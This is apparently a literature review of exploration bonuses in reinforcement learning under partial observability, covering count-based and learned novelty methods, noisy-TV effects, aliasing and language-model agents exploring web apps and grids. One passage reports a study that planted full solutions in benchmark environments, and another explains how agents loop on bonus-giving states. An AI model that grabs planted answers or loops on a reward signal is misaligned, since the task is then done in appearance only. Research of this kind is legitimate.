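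Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used policies with no memory on four MiniGrid tasks. A bonus based on lifelong counts of observations gave the best return on all four and solved the largest Door Key task. Most of the agent's useful behaviour in Door Key evidently doesn't need memory, even though the agent sees only part of the room, so Door Key results are weak evidence on whether memory limits exploration. When the same tasks used colour images, the count bonus did badly because its method of grouping similar images missed the important details.

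Kayal and colleagues also found that wide coverage doesn't guarantee a high return. One method, DIAYN, first trains a policy to learn distinguishable skills and then trains it on the task. With symbolic observations, it covered the most positions on three of the tasks but generally had the lowest return. This supports the distinction between finding information and using it, but memory can't explain the result because none of the agents had memory.

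### Training memory with novelty

*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* addresses the problem that a task's reward may never train an agent's memory. Its system, JAMEL, trains the memory with a novelty signal. An agent needs its history to tell what it has already tried, so rewarding new behaviour should also train it to use its memory.

JAMEL explores web applications. At each step it receives a description of the current page and a list of the elements it can use. A frozen model with 2 billion parameters compresses the observation and action from each past step into a single vector, and the memory keeps these vectors instead of the full text. A trained linear layer converts them into inputs for a second model with 7 billion parameters, which chooses the next action.

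The novelty signal is code coverage, which records which parts of the application's code have run. A step earns a reward of 1 if it runs any line, branch, statement or function that hasn't run before in the session, and 0 otherwise. Returning to the start page doesn't reset the record, so the agent can't earn the reward again by repeating the same actions. Coverage comes from inside the program, much like a privileged count, but JAMEL needs it only for training.

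The researchers collected training data by having a general-purpose language model with access to its full history explore 86 applications. They kept each episode up to the last step that ran new code and discarded episodes that ran none. They then trained JAMEL to imitate the actions in the resulting 24,000 examples. They therefore used the novelty signal to select examples, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

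They tested JAMEL on ten other applications for 50 steps each. The score is the average number of steps that ran new code.

| Agent | Memory | Score | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text | Full history | 19.9 | 37,878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text and screenshots | Full history | 20.9 | 46,521 |
| MAI-UI-8B | Full record, reformatted for the model | 8.4 | 5,960 |
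| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Recent steps and written summaries | 5.9 | 5,864 |
| JAMEL | One vector per past step | 20.7 | 2,122 |

JAMEL matched the larger systems while using about a twentieth of their input. It got stuck on one shopping application, where it kept clicking elements behind a pop-up. The results show that compressed memory can support exploration, but they don't isolate the benefit of training memory and exploration together. The researchers didn't test JAMEL without its memory or with training examples that hadn't been selected for novelty. The two smaller systems used for comparison also hadn't trained on JAMEL's exploration data.

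### Language-model agents that look but don't use

Language-model agents often face hidden state. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a web agent may see only the open tab or part of a page and must infer the rest of the site from its history. These agents usually work without a novelty bonus, so studying them is another way to test whether finding information is enough.

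Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (tasks in a command-line terminal) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps), it was a command described in the help text as returning the full solution. The table shows how often agents came across the solution and how often they opened the file or called the command.

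| Benchmark | Found the solution | Opened or called it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | 6% or less |

The agents' input already described the solution, so they didn't fail because they hadn't seen it. More reasoning helped on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b opened the file in 11% of runs with low reasoning effort and 37% with high effort. On SWE-Bench Verified, giving agents a dedicated editing tool improved their scores but made them less likely to open the solutions they had found.

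Training on a narrow set of tasks also reduced use of the solutions. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved 44% of tasks in a single attempt, against 35% for the other, but it called the solution command less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%) and solved fewer tasks when given ten attempts (66% against 69%).

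These results suggest that training can teach an agent to repeat a routine instead of responding to what it finds. But an agent may leave the file alone because using it looks like cheating, and the measurements don't distinguish that reason from a lack of curiosity. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests nine language models in a setup that removes most of the need for memory. The models moved through three 19 × 21 grid worlds, where each step revealed a 5 × 5 area. They received their exact position, a map of everything revealed so far, and the previous map. The researchers left out older maps because longer histories made the models loop and lose track.

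Models trained for step-by-step reasoning reliably reached the goal in all three worlds, though by longer routes than necessary. Other models were inconsistent. The models tended to move up or right, which could trap them in loops. An accurate map therefore didn't guarantee efficient exploration. The researchers used models from the GPT-5 generation and barred them from writing code or using a route planner, so the results understate what a complete agent could do.

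*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper from November 2026, argues that current language-model agents explore by varying how they sample their actions, without improving a model of their environment. It proposes reserving the word "curious" for agents that keep a predictive model, update it as they interact and use it to choose their actions. JAMEL wouldn't qualify, because it records what it has done but doesn't learn to predict what an application will do.

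## What is lost without the true state, and what history recovers

Malegaonkar and colleagues varied the agent's memory and always computed the bonus from the current observation. Other researchers have kept the agent fixed and changed the bonus's input. They usually compare against a privileged count, which counts visits to the true state using information from the simulator. The gap between agents with a privileged count and agents whose bonus depends only on observations indicates how much performance is lost when the state is hidden, and suggests how much a bonus could gain by using the history well.

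### The count inside RIDE, AGAC and NovelD

RIDE, AGAC and NovelD date from 2020 and 2021, and each combines its own measure of novelty with an episodic count. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for changing its surroundings:

b = ‖φ(oₜ₊₁) − φ(oₜ)‖ ÷ √Nₑ

Here φ is an embedding trained in much the same way as ICM's, and Nₑ is the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. AGAC rewards the agent for acting differently from a second network that imitates the policy, and adds a term proportional to 1/√Nₑ. NovelD gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode.

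RIDE's average bonuses show why the count matters. On maps with seven small rooms, a trained agent received 0.049 for opening a door and 0.018 for a step forward. If these were the bonuses before division by √Nₑ, and closing a door gave as much as opening it, an agent that opened and closed one door for 100 steps would collect 4.9 without the count, while an agent that walked onto 100 new tiles would collect 1.8. With the count, the total from the door falls to about 1.2, so exploring gives the larger total.

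Raileanu and Rocktäschel saw such loops in a 12-room task. Without the count, agents visited at most about ten different states per episode, and after training they went back and forth between two of them. Agents with the count eventually visited about 100.

Published accounts disagree about what these methods counted. According to Ramesh and colleagues, AGAC counted the agent's true positions, while RIDE and NovelD counted views of the whole grid, which also reveal the agent's direction and whether it has picked up an object. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, the preprint that introduced NovelD, define the episodic count over observations and use the raw input as its key. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* also describes the keys as the agent's observations. If the raw input was the 7 × 7 view, the count used no privileged information and would have suffered from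 aliasing, because several locations can share one view and therefore one count. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) notes this problem in its own MiniGrid counts.

### For and against a privileged count

The main argument for a privileged count is that the agent needs it only during training. The count is part of the reward and not an input to the policy, so an agent trained in a simulator can then act from observations alone. The simulator already uses the true state to compute the extrinsic reward, since it has to know whether the agent has reached the goal. There is also some theoretical support, because a learner that sees the hidden state during training can avoid the exponential complexity of some POMDPs. JAMEL's use of code coverage follows the same logic.

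Ramesh and colleagues object that the count gives the agent its exact number of visits to each state, information that partial observability removes. A robot learning in the real world has no such count, and they know of no good way to estimate one from partial observations. A privileged count can also inflate a method's results beyond what its own novelty measure would achieve. And it can give the policy rewards it can't anticipate, because an agent without memory can't know whether the next tile is new.

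Despite the objection, someone who has a simulator and wants a policy that works can still use privileged counts. But a high score with such a count is poor evidence that a bonus works when the state is hidden.

### Removing the counts

In 2022, Ramesh and colleagues tested RND, AGAC, NovelD and their own method, RC-GVF, without any counts from the simulator. RC-GVF rewards the agent where its predictions about future observations are wrong and disagree with one another. All four methods used the same learning algorithm and recurrent policy. The researchers tuned each method on the easier level of each of three task types, then ran it ten times on all six levels.

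In MultiRoom, the agent must pass through a series of rooms to reach a goal in the last one. KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze require a key to open a locked door, and in the harder ObstructedMaze level, balls also block the doors. The last column of the table compares RC-GVF with a wider view for its bonus against AGAC and NovelD with privileged counts.

| Level | All four methods without counts | RC-GVF with a wider view |
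|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom-N7-S8 | RC-GVF best | Competitive with counts |
| KeyCorridor-S4R3 | RC-GVF best | Competitive with counts |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | All about equally good | Competitive with counts |
| MultiRoom-N12-S10 | All struggled | Competitive with counts |
| KeyCorridor-S5R3 | All struggled | Competitive with counts |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb | All struggled | Did not solve it |

Without counts, AGAC succeeded only on ObstructedMaze-2Dlh, whichever settings the researchers tried. When they added counts of the agent's true position, AGAC and NovelD improved and solved the three levels on which every method had struggled. This agrees with the other 2022 test, in the E3B paper, where RIDE, AGAC and NovelD all failed without their counts.

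Later bonuses have worked without the simulator on levels at least as hard. DEIR learned a larger KeyCorridor and the full ObstructedMaze in 2023, and ETD learned the full ObstructedMaze in 2025, both with bonuses computed from what the agent itself receives. The 2022 failures are therefore better explained by weaknesses in those four bonuses than by any limit that hidden state imposes.

### Counts on their own

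If the count contributes so much, an agent might not need the rest of the bonus. Ramesh and colleagues trained agents on a bonus of 1/√Nₑ alone, where Nₑ counted visits to the agent's true position. Over five runs, these agents solved both MultiRoom levels. On the 12-room level, RC-GVF multiplied by the count did worse than the count alone. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the two signals interfere with each other and suggest adding them instead of multiplying them.

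Raileanu and Rocktäschel had found the opposite in 2020, when agents with only an episodic count solved none of their tasks. The scale of the bonus may explain much of the difference. For this test, Raileanu and Rocktäschel kept RIDE's settings, which multiply the bonus by 0.1 or 0.5. Those weights suited a bonus that averaged about 0.02 for a step forward, whereas a bare count gives 1 for every first visit. Ramesh and colleagues tuned the weight and chose 0.005. With that weight, 100 new positions earn 0.5 in total, close to the roughly 0.65 that a good agent earns for finishing a 12-room level. With a weight of 0.1, the same positions earn 10, so the agent has little incentive to reach the goal. The two groups may also have counted different things.

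Adding an episodic count doesn't fix every novelty measure. When Zhang and colleagues restricted RND's bonus to first visits in 2020, RND solved KeyCorridor-S4R3 and MultiRoom-N7-S8 but still failed on KeyCorridor-S5R3 and MultiRoom-N12-S10.

The count must also cover the right part of the state. MiniHack observations include a clock, so no whole observation ever repeats and every count stays at 1. NovelD therefore needed hand-picked counts of positions or messages there. An exact count of the full state would have the same problem, because the state includes the clock. A privileged count of positions thus gives the agent both access to the true state and a designer's decision about which part of it matters.

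### A wider view, or the whole map

Ramesh and colleagues tried a panorama of all four directions as a substitute for the count. They used it only to compute the bonus, and the policy kept the ordinary view. When no walls block the view, the panorama covers 133 different tiles instead of 49. With it, RC-GVF comfortably solved MultiRoom-N12-S10 and KeyCorridor-S5R3, which it had failed to solve with the ordinary view. RND struggled even with the panorama, so a wide view isn't sufficient by itself.

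The panorama also gives the agent a little privileged information. It assumes that the agent can turn full circle after every move without using extra steps, or that it has extra sensors on its sides and back. Many robots could carry such sensors, so a panorama is easier to justify outside a simulator than a count of true positions.

Two other studies gave the bonus the whole map. FoMoRL, the method in Gupta, Karkus and colleagues' *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), kept RIDE's formula but replaced its learned embedding with CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. With images of the partial view, it scored 0 on MultiRoom levels with 10 and 12 rooms after 80 million frames. When the bonus received an image of the whole grid and the policy kept the partial view, it scored 0.63 and 0.64 and needed only 22 to 24 million frames.

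Gupta and colleagues concluded from the training logs that the partial view had encouraged the agent to collect its bonus nearby. It moved from cell to cell to vary what it saw, opened doors only when they came into view, and used most of the episode before it could reach the goal.

Andres and Del Ser (2024), in *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, compared partial and full inputs for both RIDE and FoMoRL. The policy had no memory and always received the 7 × 7 view. The episodic term counted partial views, so the only privileged information was the input to the embedding. The table gives the number of steps, in millions, that agents needed to converge, over three runs. A dash means they didn't learn the task.

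| Level | RIDE, partial | RIDE, full | FoMoRL, partial | FoMoRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom-N7-S4 | 1.53 | 0.93 | 4.03 | 0.58 |
| MultiRoom-N7-S8 | – | – | – | 2.8 |
| MultiRoom-N12-S10 | – | – | – | 4.06 |
| KeyCorridor-S3R3 | 6.82 | 2.07 | 5.29 | 5.13 |
| KeyCorridor-S4R3 | – | 7.92 | 17.06 | 8.15 |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | 39.03 | 29.02 | 19.92 | 16.53 |

The full state helped wherever agents learned at all, except that it made almost no difference to FoMoRL on KeyCorridor-S3R3. With the full state, RIDE did better than FoMoRL on the KeyCorridor levels. Andres and Del Ser suggest that the greater variety of objects there helps RIDE learn good features, while the CLIP features that FoMoRL uses stay fixed.

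An image of the whole map removes both errors that partial views cause. Identical rooms appear at different places in the image, so they are not aliased. A turn changes only the agent's marker, so it no longer looks like a large change. The image also shows rooms the agent has never entered, which no history could reveal. This probably matters little here, because the bonus depends on the difference between consecutive images, and a room that looks the same in both should contribute little.

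Andres and Del Ser also removed the episodic count while keeping the full state. FoMoRL then needed 11.9 million steps instead of 2.8 million on MultiRoom-N7-S8, and 25.3 million instead of 4.06 million on MultiRoom-N12-S10. RIDE failed on both levels with or without the count, so its failures don't support their conclusion that the count is critical, especially for RIDE. On ObstructedMaze-2Dlh, both methods converged slightly sooner without the count, but with only three runs, the difference could be due to chance. Even with the full state, then, remembering what the agent has visited in the episode often helps, but not on every task.

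### What history could recover in principle

In standard MiniGrid, an agent could count its visits to each position within an episode without access to the simulator's state, because the count needs only the agent's position relative to where it started. The agent knows its own turns and forward moves, and it sees the tile in front of it, so it knows whether each forward move succeeded. Adding up the moves gives its exact relative position, a method called dead reckoning. The agent could also remember which doors it has opened and what it is carrying, since it causes nearly all of the changes in these worlds.

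The history therefore contains the information in a privileged position count. Performance fell in the 2022 tests because the bonuses didn't extract this information. Dead reckoning becomes inexact when wheels slip or obstacles are invisible, and the agent then needs something closer to a belief. The ablations of DEIR and RC-GVF, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, address whether a learned summary of the history can do the same job.

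### What the recurrent network adds to DEIR

DEIR divides the squared distance between two views by the distance between the histories that led to them. Wan and colleagues call this scaling the mutual-information term, after the quantity it approximates. In 2023 they tested how much it matters on the largest KeyCorridor level, made harder by a 3 × 3 view, strong observation noise and invisible obstacles. They ran five versions for 10 million frames.

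| How the embeddings train | Recurrent network | Mutual-information term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true next observations from false ones | Yes | Yes | Best |
| Telling true next observations from false ones | Yes | No | Much worse |
| Telling true next observations from false ones | No | No | Almost the same as with the recurrent network |
| Inferring the action | Yes | Yes | Clearly worse than the best |
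| Predicting the next observation | Yes | Yes | Learned nothing useful |

The recurrent network alone brought almost no gain. Wan and colleagues attribute the whole improvement over the plain discriminator (the network that distinguishes true observations from false ones) to the mutual-information term. They also consider the discriminator essential, because the same formula did worse with embeddings from the other two training tasks.

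The mutual-information term brings history into the bonus, so these results don't show that history is useless. Without the term, the bonus depends only on the distance between views, and the recurrent network can affect it only indirectly, by changing how the view embeddings train. Adding the term brings in the history and changes the formula at the same time. Suppose a new view is 0.4 away from an earlier one. With the term, the comparison gives 0.8 if the histories are 0.2 apart and 0.16 if they are 1.0 apart. Without the term, it gives 0.4 in both cases.

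A sixth version could separate the two changes by keeping the formula but replacing the distance between histories in the denominator with the distance between the two earlier views. If this version did as well as DEIR, the gain would come from comparing the new view with the previous one, which requires only one step of memory. If it did much worse, the gain would come from the history.

### What the recurrent predictor adds to RC-GVF

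Ramesh and colleagues ran their ablations on KeyCorridor-S5R3. With the discount set to 0, RC-GVF's predictors estimate only the current pseudo-rewards, which are the outputs of its fixed random network. In this setting, the agent performed much better with a recurrent predictor than with one that received only the current panorama.

Most of this gain disappeared when the recurrent predictor received only past observations, without the past actions and pseudo-rewards. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that past pseudo-rewards help the predictor on observations it hasn't trained on, which are common when every episode has a new map. Consecutive panoramas are similar, so the random network's latest outputs are good predictors of its next one.

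If they are right, the history helps the bonus by supplying fresh examples of how the random network responds, not by helping it work out where the agent is. The predictor can use these examples to avoid treating all of every new map as novel. It might also make smaller errors on views like earlier ones in the episode, which would give a lifelong bonus some of the effect of an episodic one.

But the observation-only version removed both past actions and pseudo-rewards, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. An agent needs its past actions for dead reckoning. A version with observations and actions but no pseudo-rewards would test whether the predictor can use the history to track the agent's position.

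When the predictors looked further ahead, with a discount of 0.6, history mattered less than the variance factor, which cancels the bonus when the predictors agree. Removing either the recurrence or the variance factor made performance worse, but removing the recurrence did less harm. The best horizon depended on the task. Long horizons, up to a discount of 0.95, worked best on KeyCorridor-S5R3, while on MultiRoom-N12-S10 short and medium horizons worked well and long ones did worse.

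RC-GVF's clearest win was on the diabolical lock and involved no recurrent network. After 20 million frames there, NovelD averaged column 45 and AGAC column 6, no better than RND's 46. Giving RND a predictor as large as RC-GVF's lowered its average to column 34, so predictor size doesn't explain RC-GVF's lead.

### The comparison that would settle the question

There is fairly strong evidence, from several groups and more than one learning algorithm, that agents need some way to recognise where they have been within an episode. The evidence that a learned history embedding provides this is much weaker. DEIR's ablation and the main one for RC-GVF each cover a single KeyCorridor level, and neither isolates the effect of history. Guo's frozen recurrences come closer to isolating it because they change only the bonus's input, but their lead is based on only four or five runs per task.

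Nearly all of these tests also used grid worlds, where aliasing is common. In the textured 3-D mazes of Savinov and colleagues (2018), a privileged count improved on having no bonus, and a bonus based on single views achieved about 70% of that improvement when the goal was never in the starting room and 66% when doors lengthened the route. Hidden state may therefore impair exploration more in MiniGrid than in environments where views are more distinctive.

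A decisive experiment would use one bonus formula, such as E3B's, and change only its input, comparing the current view, a position from dead reckoning, a learned history embedding, a frozen recurrence and the true position. The policy's memory would have to stay the same, because Malegaonkar and colleagues found that the same bonus can help one kind of memory greatly and another hardly at all. Each input would need its own search for the bonus weight, since a poor weight may explain why counts looked useless in RIDE's ablation.

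The result could be a single number for each task:

share recovered = (score with history − score with view) ÷ (score with true position − score with view)

If agents succeed 20% of the time with the view, 65% with the history and 80% with the true position, the history recovers 75% of the success rate lost when the state is hidden. The researchers could vary aliasing, measured by H(S|X), the uncertainty about the state that remains after one observation. With no aliasing, the scores with the view and the true position should be nearly equal, so the history would have almost nothing to recover.

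Dead reckoning, which adds up the agent's moves, would help explain a low share. If it matched the true position while the learned embedding did no better than the view, the history would contain the necessary information and training would be failing to extract it. Making some moves fail without any visible sign would then show whether a learned summary can still work when dead reckoning does not.

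## Noisy, narrowed and occluded observations

Noisy observations cause spurious novelty, while narrow or blocked views cause aliasing. Researchers have tested bonuses under noise far more often than under occlusion, and a method that handles noise may not reduce aliasing at all.

### Why noise breaks a count

In 2023, Wan and colleagues scaled the 147 numbers in a MiniGrid view to between 0 and 1 and added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number at every step. If the agent sees the same scene twice, the two readings of each number differ by a random amount with variance 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The squared distance between the two views therefore averages 147 × 0.02 = 2.94, so they are about 1.7 apart. Because no view ever repeats exactly, every step counts as a first visit.

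Under the count rule, an agent that stands in one cell for 100 steps normally earns a total bonus of about 18.6. With this noise it earns 100, as much as an agent that visits 100 different cells. NovelD's first-visit condition also holds at every step, so the agent can again collect the bonus by stepping back and forth across the edge of the known area.

Rounding each number to the nearest legal value doesn't solve the problem. Even if rounding restored each number 99% of the time, all 147 would be correct in only 23% of views, and two views of the same cell would match about 5% of the time.

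A bonus that measures distance can distinguish cells that differ enough. Two observations of the same cell are 1.7 apart, give or take 0.1. If two cells also differ by 0.5 in ten of the numbers, their observations are about 2.3 apart, well outside that range. Noise still hides small changes. If opening a door changes one number by 0.5, the typical distance rises only from 1.71 to 1.79. A learned embedding can do better by depending mainly on the number that describes the door, where a change of 0.5 is large compared with noise of about 0.14.

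### The noisy-TV problem

Noise in one place can trap an agent that receives a bonus for prediction error. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. In a new room, the error might start at 1 and halve with every visit. From the fourth visit onwards, the room gives a smaller bonus than the screen, so an agent that follows the bonus stays in front of the screen.

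Burda and colleagues trace prediction errors to four causes: too little experience, randomness, a model that lacks necessary information or is too limited to fit the data, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND's fixed target avoids errors from randomness and missing information.

When the state is hidden, the predictor lacks information. Suppose two corridors look identical, but one ends at a red room and the other at a blue one. A predictor that receives only the current view keeps making errors at the end of both corridors, just as it does at the screen, but it could be right every time if it remembered which corridor the agent had entered. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) warns that partial observability can cause the same problem as true randomness.

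If each of the 147 numbers in every view carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 147 × 0.01 = 1.47 in every cell. This noise doesn't make any cell more attractive than another, so the agent doesn't get stuck, but the extra error from a new room has to stand out against the background error. Tests with noise on every observation therefore measure a different weakness from tests with a television.

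### Noise on every observation

Wan and colleagues changed four MiniGrid tasks, including the largest versions of Door Key and Key Corridor, in three ways each, making 12 modified tasks. One change cut the view from 7 × 7 to 3 × 3 tiles, another added Gaussian noise to the observations, and the third made obstacles look like floor, though they still blocked the agent. The researchers compared DEIR, ICM, RND, NovelD, Never Give Up's bonus and an agent without a bonus, with 20 runs for each.

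DEIR was the most robust method under all three changes, and its lead was largest under noise. By the end of training, its return was at most 25% lower than on the unmodified tasks, while the other methods lost nearly all of theirs in three of the four noisy tasks. Wan and colleagues point out that their noise is harsher than in earlier tests. The ICM tests replaced up to 40% of the image with white noise, and the NovelD tests let one object change colour when the agent triggered it.

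In 2025, Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with five runs per method. They report a noise variance of 0.1, which is a standard deviation of 0.32. If they scaled the views as Wan and colleagues did, two views of the same cell were about 5.4 apart. NovelD learned the largest Door Key task well without noise but failed completely with it. E3B and DEIR still did reasonably well with noise, and ETD did best.

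Both groups found that the performance of NovelD, which depends on exact counts, collapses under noise. The methods that still worked all compare learned embeddings, and their training does little to make the network encode independent noise.

Random noise carries no information about the agent's action, so E3B's inverse-dynamics training doesn't favour encoding it. But the elliptical formula itself gives little protection if noise does reach the embedding. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaked into all 256 dimensions. With λ = 0.1, the noise alone would give the first view a bonus of 256 × 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 25.6, compared with 10 for a new view in the earlier one-hot example. Ten steps later the noise would still contribute about 24.6, because ten views can cover at most ten of the 256 directions.

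DEIR's training task, telling true next observations from false ones, likewise gives no reason to encode independent noise. For ETD, the effect of noise cancels out in the mathematics. The score that minimises its loss is, up to a constant,

f(x, y) = log( p(y | x) ÷ p(y) )

where p(y | x) is the probability of reaching y some time after x, and p(y) is how common y is overall. Independent noise makes any exact view y much rarer, but it changes both probabilities by the same factor. The ratio, and the distance that ETD computes from it, depend only on the cell behind the noise, provided that the network can still recognise the cell.

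Noise that persists from step to step should be harder for DEIR and ETD. A step counter in the corner of the view, for example, would help DEIR's network identify which candidate came next and ETD's network identify which views belong together. Training would therefore favor encoding the counter in both networks, and then no view would ever look fully familiar. E3B's training does not favor encoding it, because the counter advances whatever the agent does. MiniHack's clock is such a counter, and E3B did well there in 2022. The noise tests for DEIR and ETD did not include one.

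The hand-picked counts that NovelD needed in MiniHack can be fragile. According to *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, the version that counted text messages could fail completely in multi-room tasks when episodes started with the doors open, because the agent then saw no message on entering a new room.

### Noise that the agent can trigger

Some environments let an agent produce noise whenever it chooses. In 2018, the *Large-Scale Study* placed a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this experiment showed that curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features is vulnerable to such noise. If a random image appears only after the agent changes the channel, encoding it helps the network predict the action. E3B's agents had a similar problem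 in MiniHack, where they went through useless actions to see the resulting messages.

The harm depends on how much of the noise the features keep. In the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues, a button press in play mode determines the digit on the display, and the digit's colour is random. Inferring the action requires only the digit, and an episodic bonus on two digits would soon run out. But training doesn't penalise a network for also encoding the colour.

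In 2025, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* used MountainCar to test noise that the agent can trigger. In this task, a car moves in a valley and the agent observes its position and speed. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited during training, averaged over five runs. The table shows six of the seven bonuses.

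| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Temporal distance (ETD) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

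Inverse-dynamics features went from nearly the best coverage to the worst. Part of every drop in coverage may be unrelated to curiosity, because the extra action freezes the car whenever its value is above zero. An agent choosing at random therefore loses about half of its steps.

ETD's weakness comes from how it defines distance. Suppose a television has 100 equally likely channels and the agent always presses the button. A given channel takes 100 presses on average to appear. With γ = 0.99, its temporal distance from the current image is about 0.70, roughly 70 times the distance for a step the agent always takes. In 100 presses, the agent would see about 63 different channels and collect a bonus of about 0.70 for nearly every one. Savinov and colleagues designed their reachability bonus to avoid this problem.

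A smaller test in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* agrees with this calculation. An image of a handwritten 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. ETD gave the random transitions a larger bonus throughout the test. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' good results, because their noise blurred every view of a place without adding new images.

Ensemble disagreement resists noise because the models' predictions eventually converge on the average outcome. For the screen that shows 0 or 1, suppose each model estimates the average from its own n viewings. The variance between the models' estimates is then 0.25/n, which is 0.025 after 10 viewings and 0.0025 after 100, while the prediction error stays at 0.25. The agent is still drawn to the screen early on, when the models have seen few frames. The ensemble also takes more computation, because the agent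 must train and run several models.

Rewarding learning progress takes less computing. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* traces the idea to work from 1991, which counted an outcome as interesting if its prediction error fell over time. LPM trains one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the previous version's error would have been. The bonus is

b = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

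If the error on a new room falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the bonus is log(0.50 ÷ 0.40) = 0.22. On the random screen, the error stays the same on average, so the bonus averages about zero. In the test with handwritten digits, LPM's bonus reached zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 steps, while AMA, the method from the 2021 paper, took about 400.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a similar idea. A second network, the critic, estimates the error that will remain after the world model finishes learning, and the bonus is the current error minus that estimate. For the screen this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for a new room with fixed contents it could be 1 − 0 = 1. In a grid world with both predictable and random transitions, this bonus trained a more accurate world model, and trained it faster, than raw prediction error, visit counts or RND.

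*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also tested methods in a 3-D maze with camera images and 2,176 possible states. Without noise, ETD covered the most states, at 1,276. LPM led with 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels, and with 1,340 when the idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. The other methods lost coverage under noise, especially with the photographs.

LPM's advantage is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Its reported average of 1,347.6 states across the three conditions implies about 1,269 without noise, so it reached more states with the noisy wall than without it. Noise shouldn't help an agent explore, so some of the differences between conditions are probably due to chance. On MountainCar, the ensemble's coverage under noise was only six points below LPM's, and LPM's results varied by about 15 points between runs. DEIR, ETD and LPM also each performed best in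 the noise tests that their own designers set up.

### Narrow views and hidden obstacles

Cutting the standard 7 × 7 view to 3 × 3 tiles removes 82% of its area. In an empty room of 6 × 6 tiles, an agent with the 7 × 7 view always sees the wall ahead and one side wall. From these walls and its compass direction, it can work out which cell it is in. With a 3 × 3 view, the agent sees only floor from 16 of the 36 cells in each direction it can face. An episodic count of observations rewards the first of these views in each direction and then treats the other cells as already seen.

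Invisible obstacles also create aliasing, because a blocked tile looks the same as a free one. They can trap an agent that earns a bonus for prediction error. Suppose a predictor without memory has learned that the agent can usually step onto floor. Each time the agent pushes against the same hidden obstacle, the predictor wrongly predicts that the view will move forward, so the agent can keep earning the bonus there. A predictor with memory could learn from the first collision.

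Remedies for noise don't fix this. Learning progress, Curiosity-Critic's estimate of the remaining error and ensemble disagreement all reduce the bonus where prediction errors stop shrinking or the models agree. A model without memory can't distinguish hidden state from chance, so the bonus would fade at the end of the two identical corridors even though the agent still had something to learn. Bhaskara and Wang say their estimate also absorbs errors that a particular model can't reduce. They consider this a good use of limited capacity, but the estimate would also absorb errors caused by the model's lack of memory.

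The remedies for aliasing are a wider view, a history or a belief. Giving only the bonus a wider view helped RC-GVF in 2022, and it adds no memory in which noise could accumulate. A history can reduce noise if the agent knows which of its observations show the same scene. The average of 16 looks from one spot has a quarter of the noise of a single look, so two such averages are about 0.43 apart instead of 1.7. Once the agent moves, it has to know how it moved to combine old and new views.

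A belief handles both problems by weighting each observation according to the sensor's reliability. This worked well in Zamboni and colleagues' 2024 experiments in small grid worlds, where the agents knew exactly how the sensor behaved.

Direct evidence on occlusion is limited and comes mainly from Wan and colleagues' eight tasks with narrowed views or invisible obstacles. DEIR did better than the other methods on these tasks, although its bonus is zero for any view that exactly matches an earlier one in the episode. The changes also affected the policy's input, so they could have lowered returns by making the bonus worse or by giving the policy less information. Malegaonkar and colleagues used a 3 × 3 view in 2026 to make a memory task harder, but didn't vary its size to test the bonus. The noise tests of ETD and LPM didn't vary the field of view.

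LPM's photographs hide the maze for a step, but only when the agent chooses the idle action. Blanking the view at random would be a different test. All blank frames look alike, so an episodic bonus on observations would reward the first one at most, and the agent would get no bonus for new cells it crossed while the view was blank. An agent that counted its own moves could keep recording new positions during the gap, but it couldn't check whether an obstacle had stopped it until the view returned.
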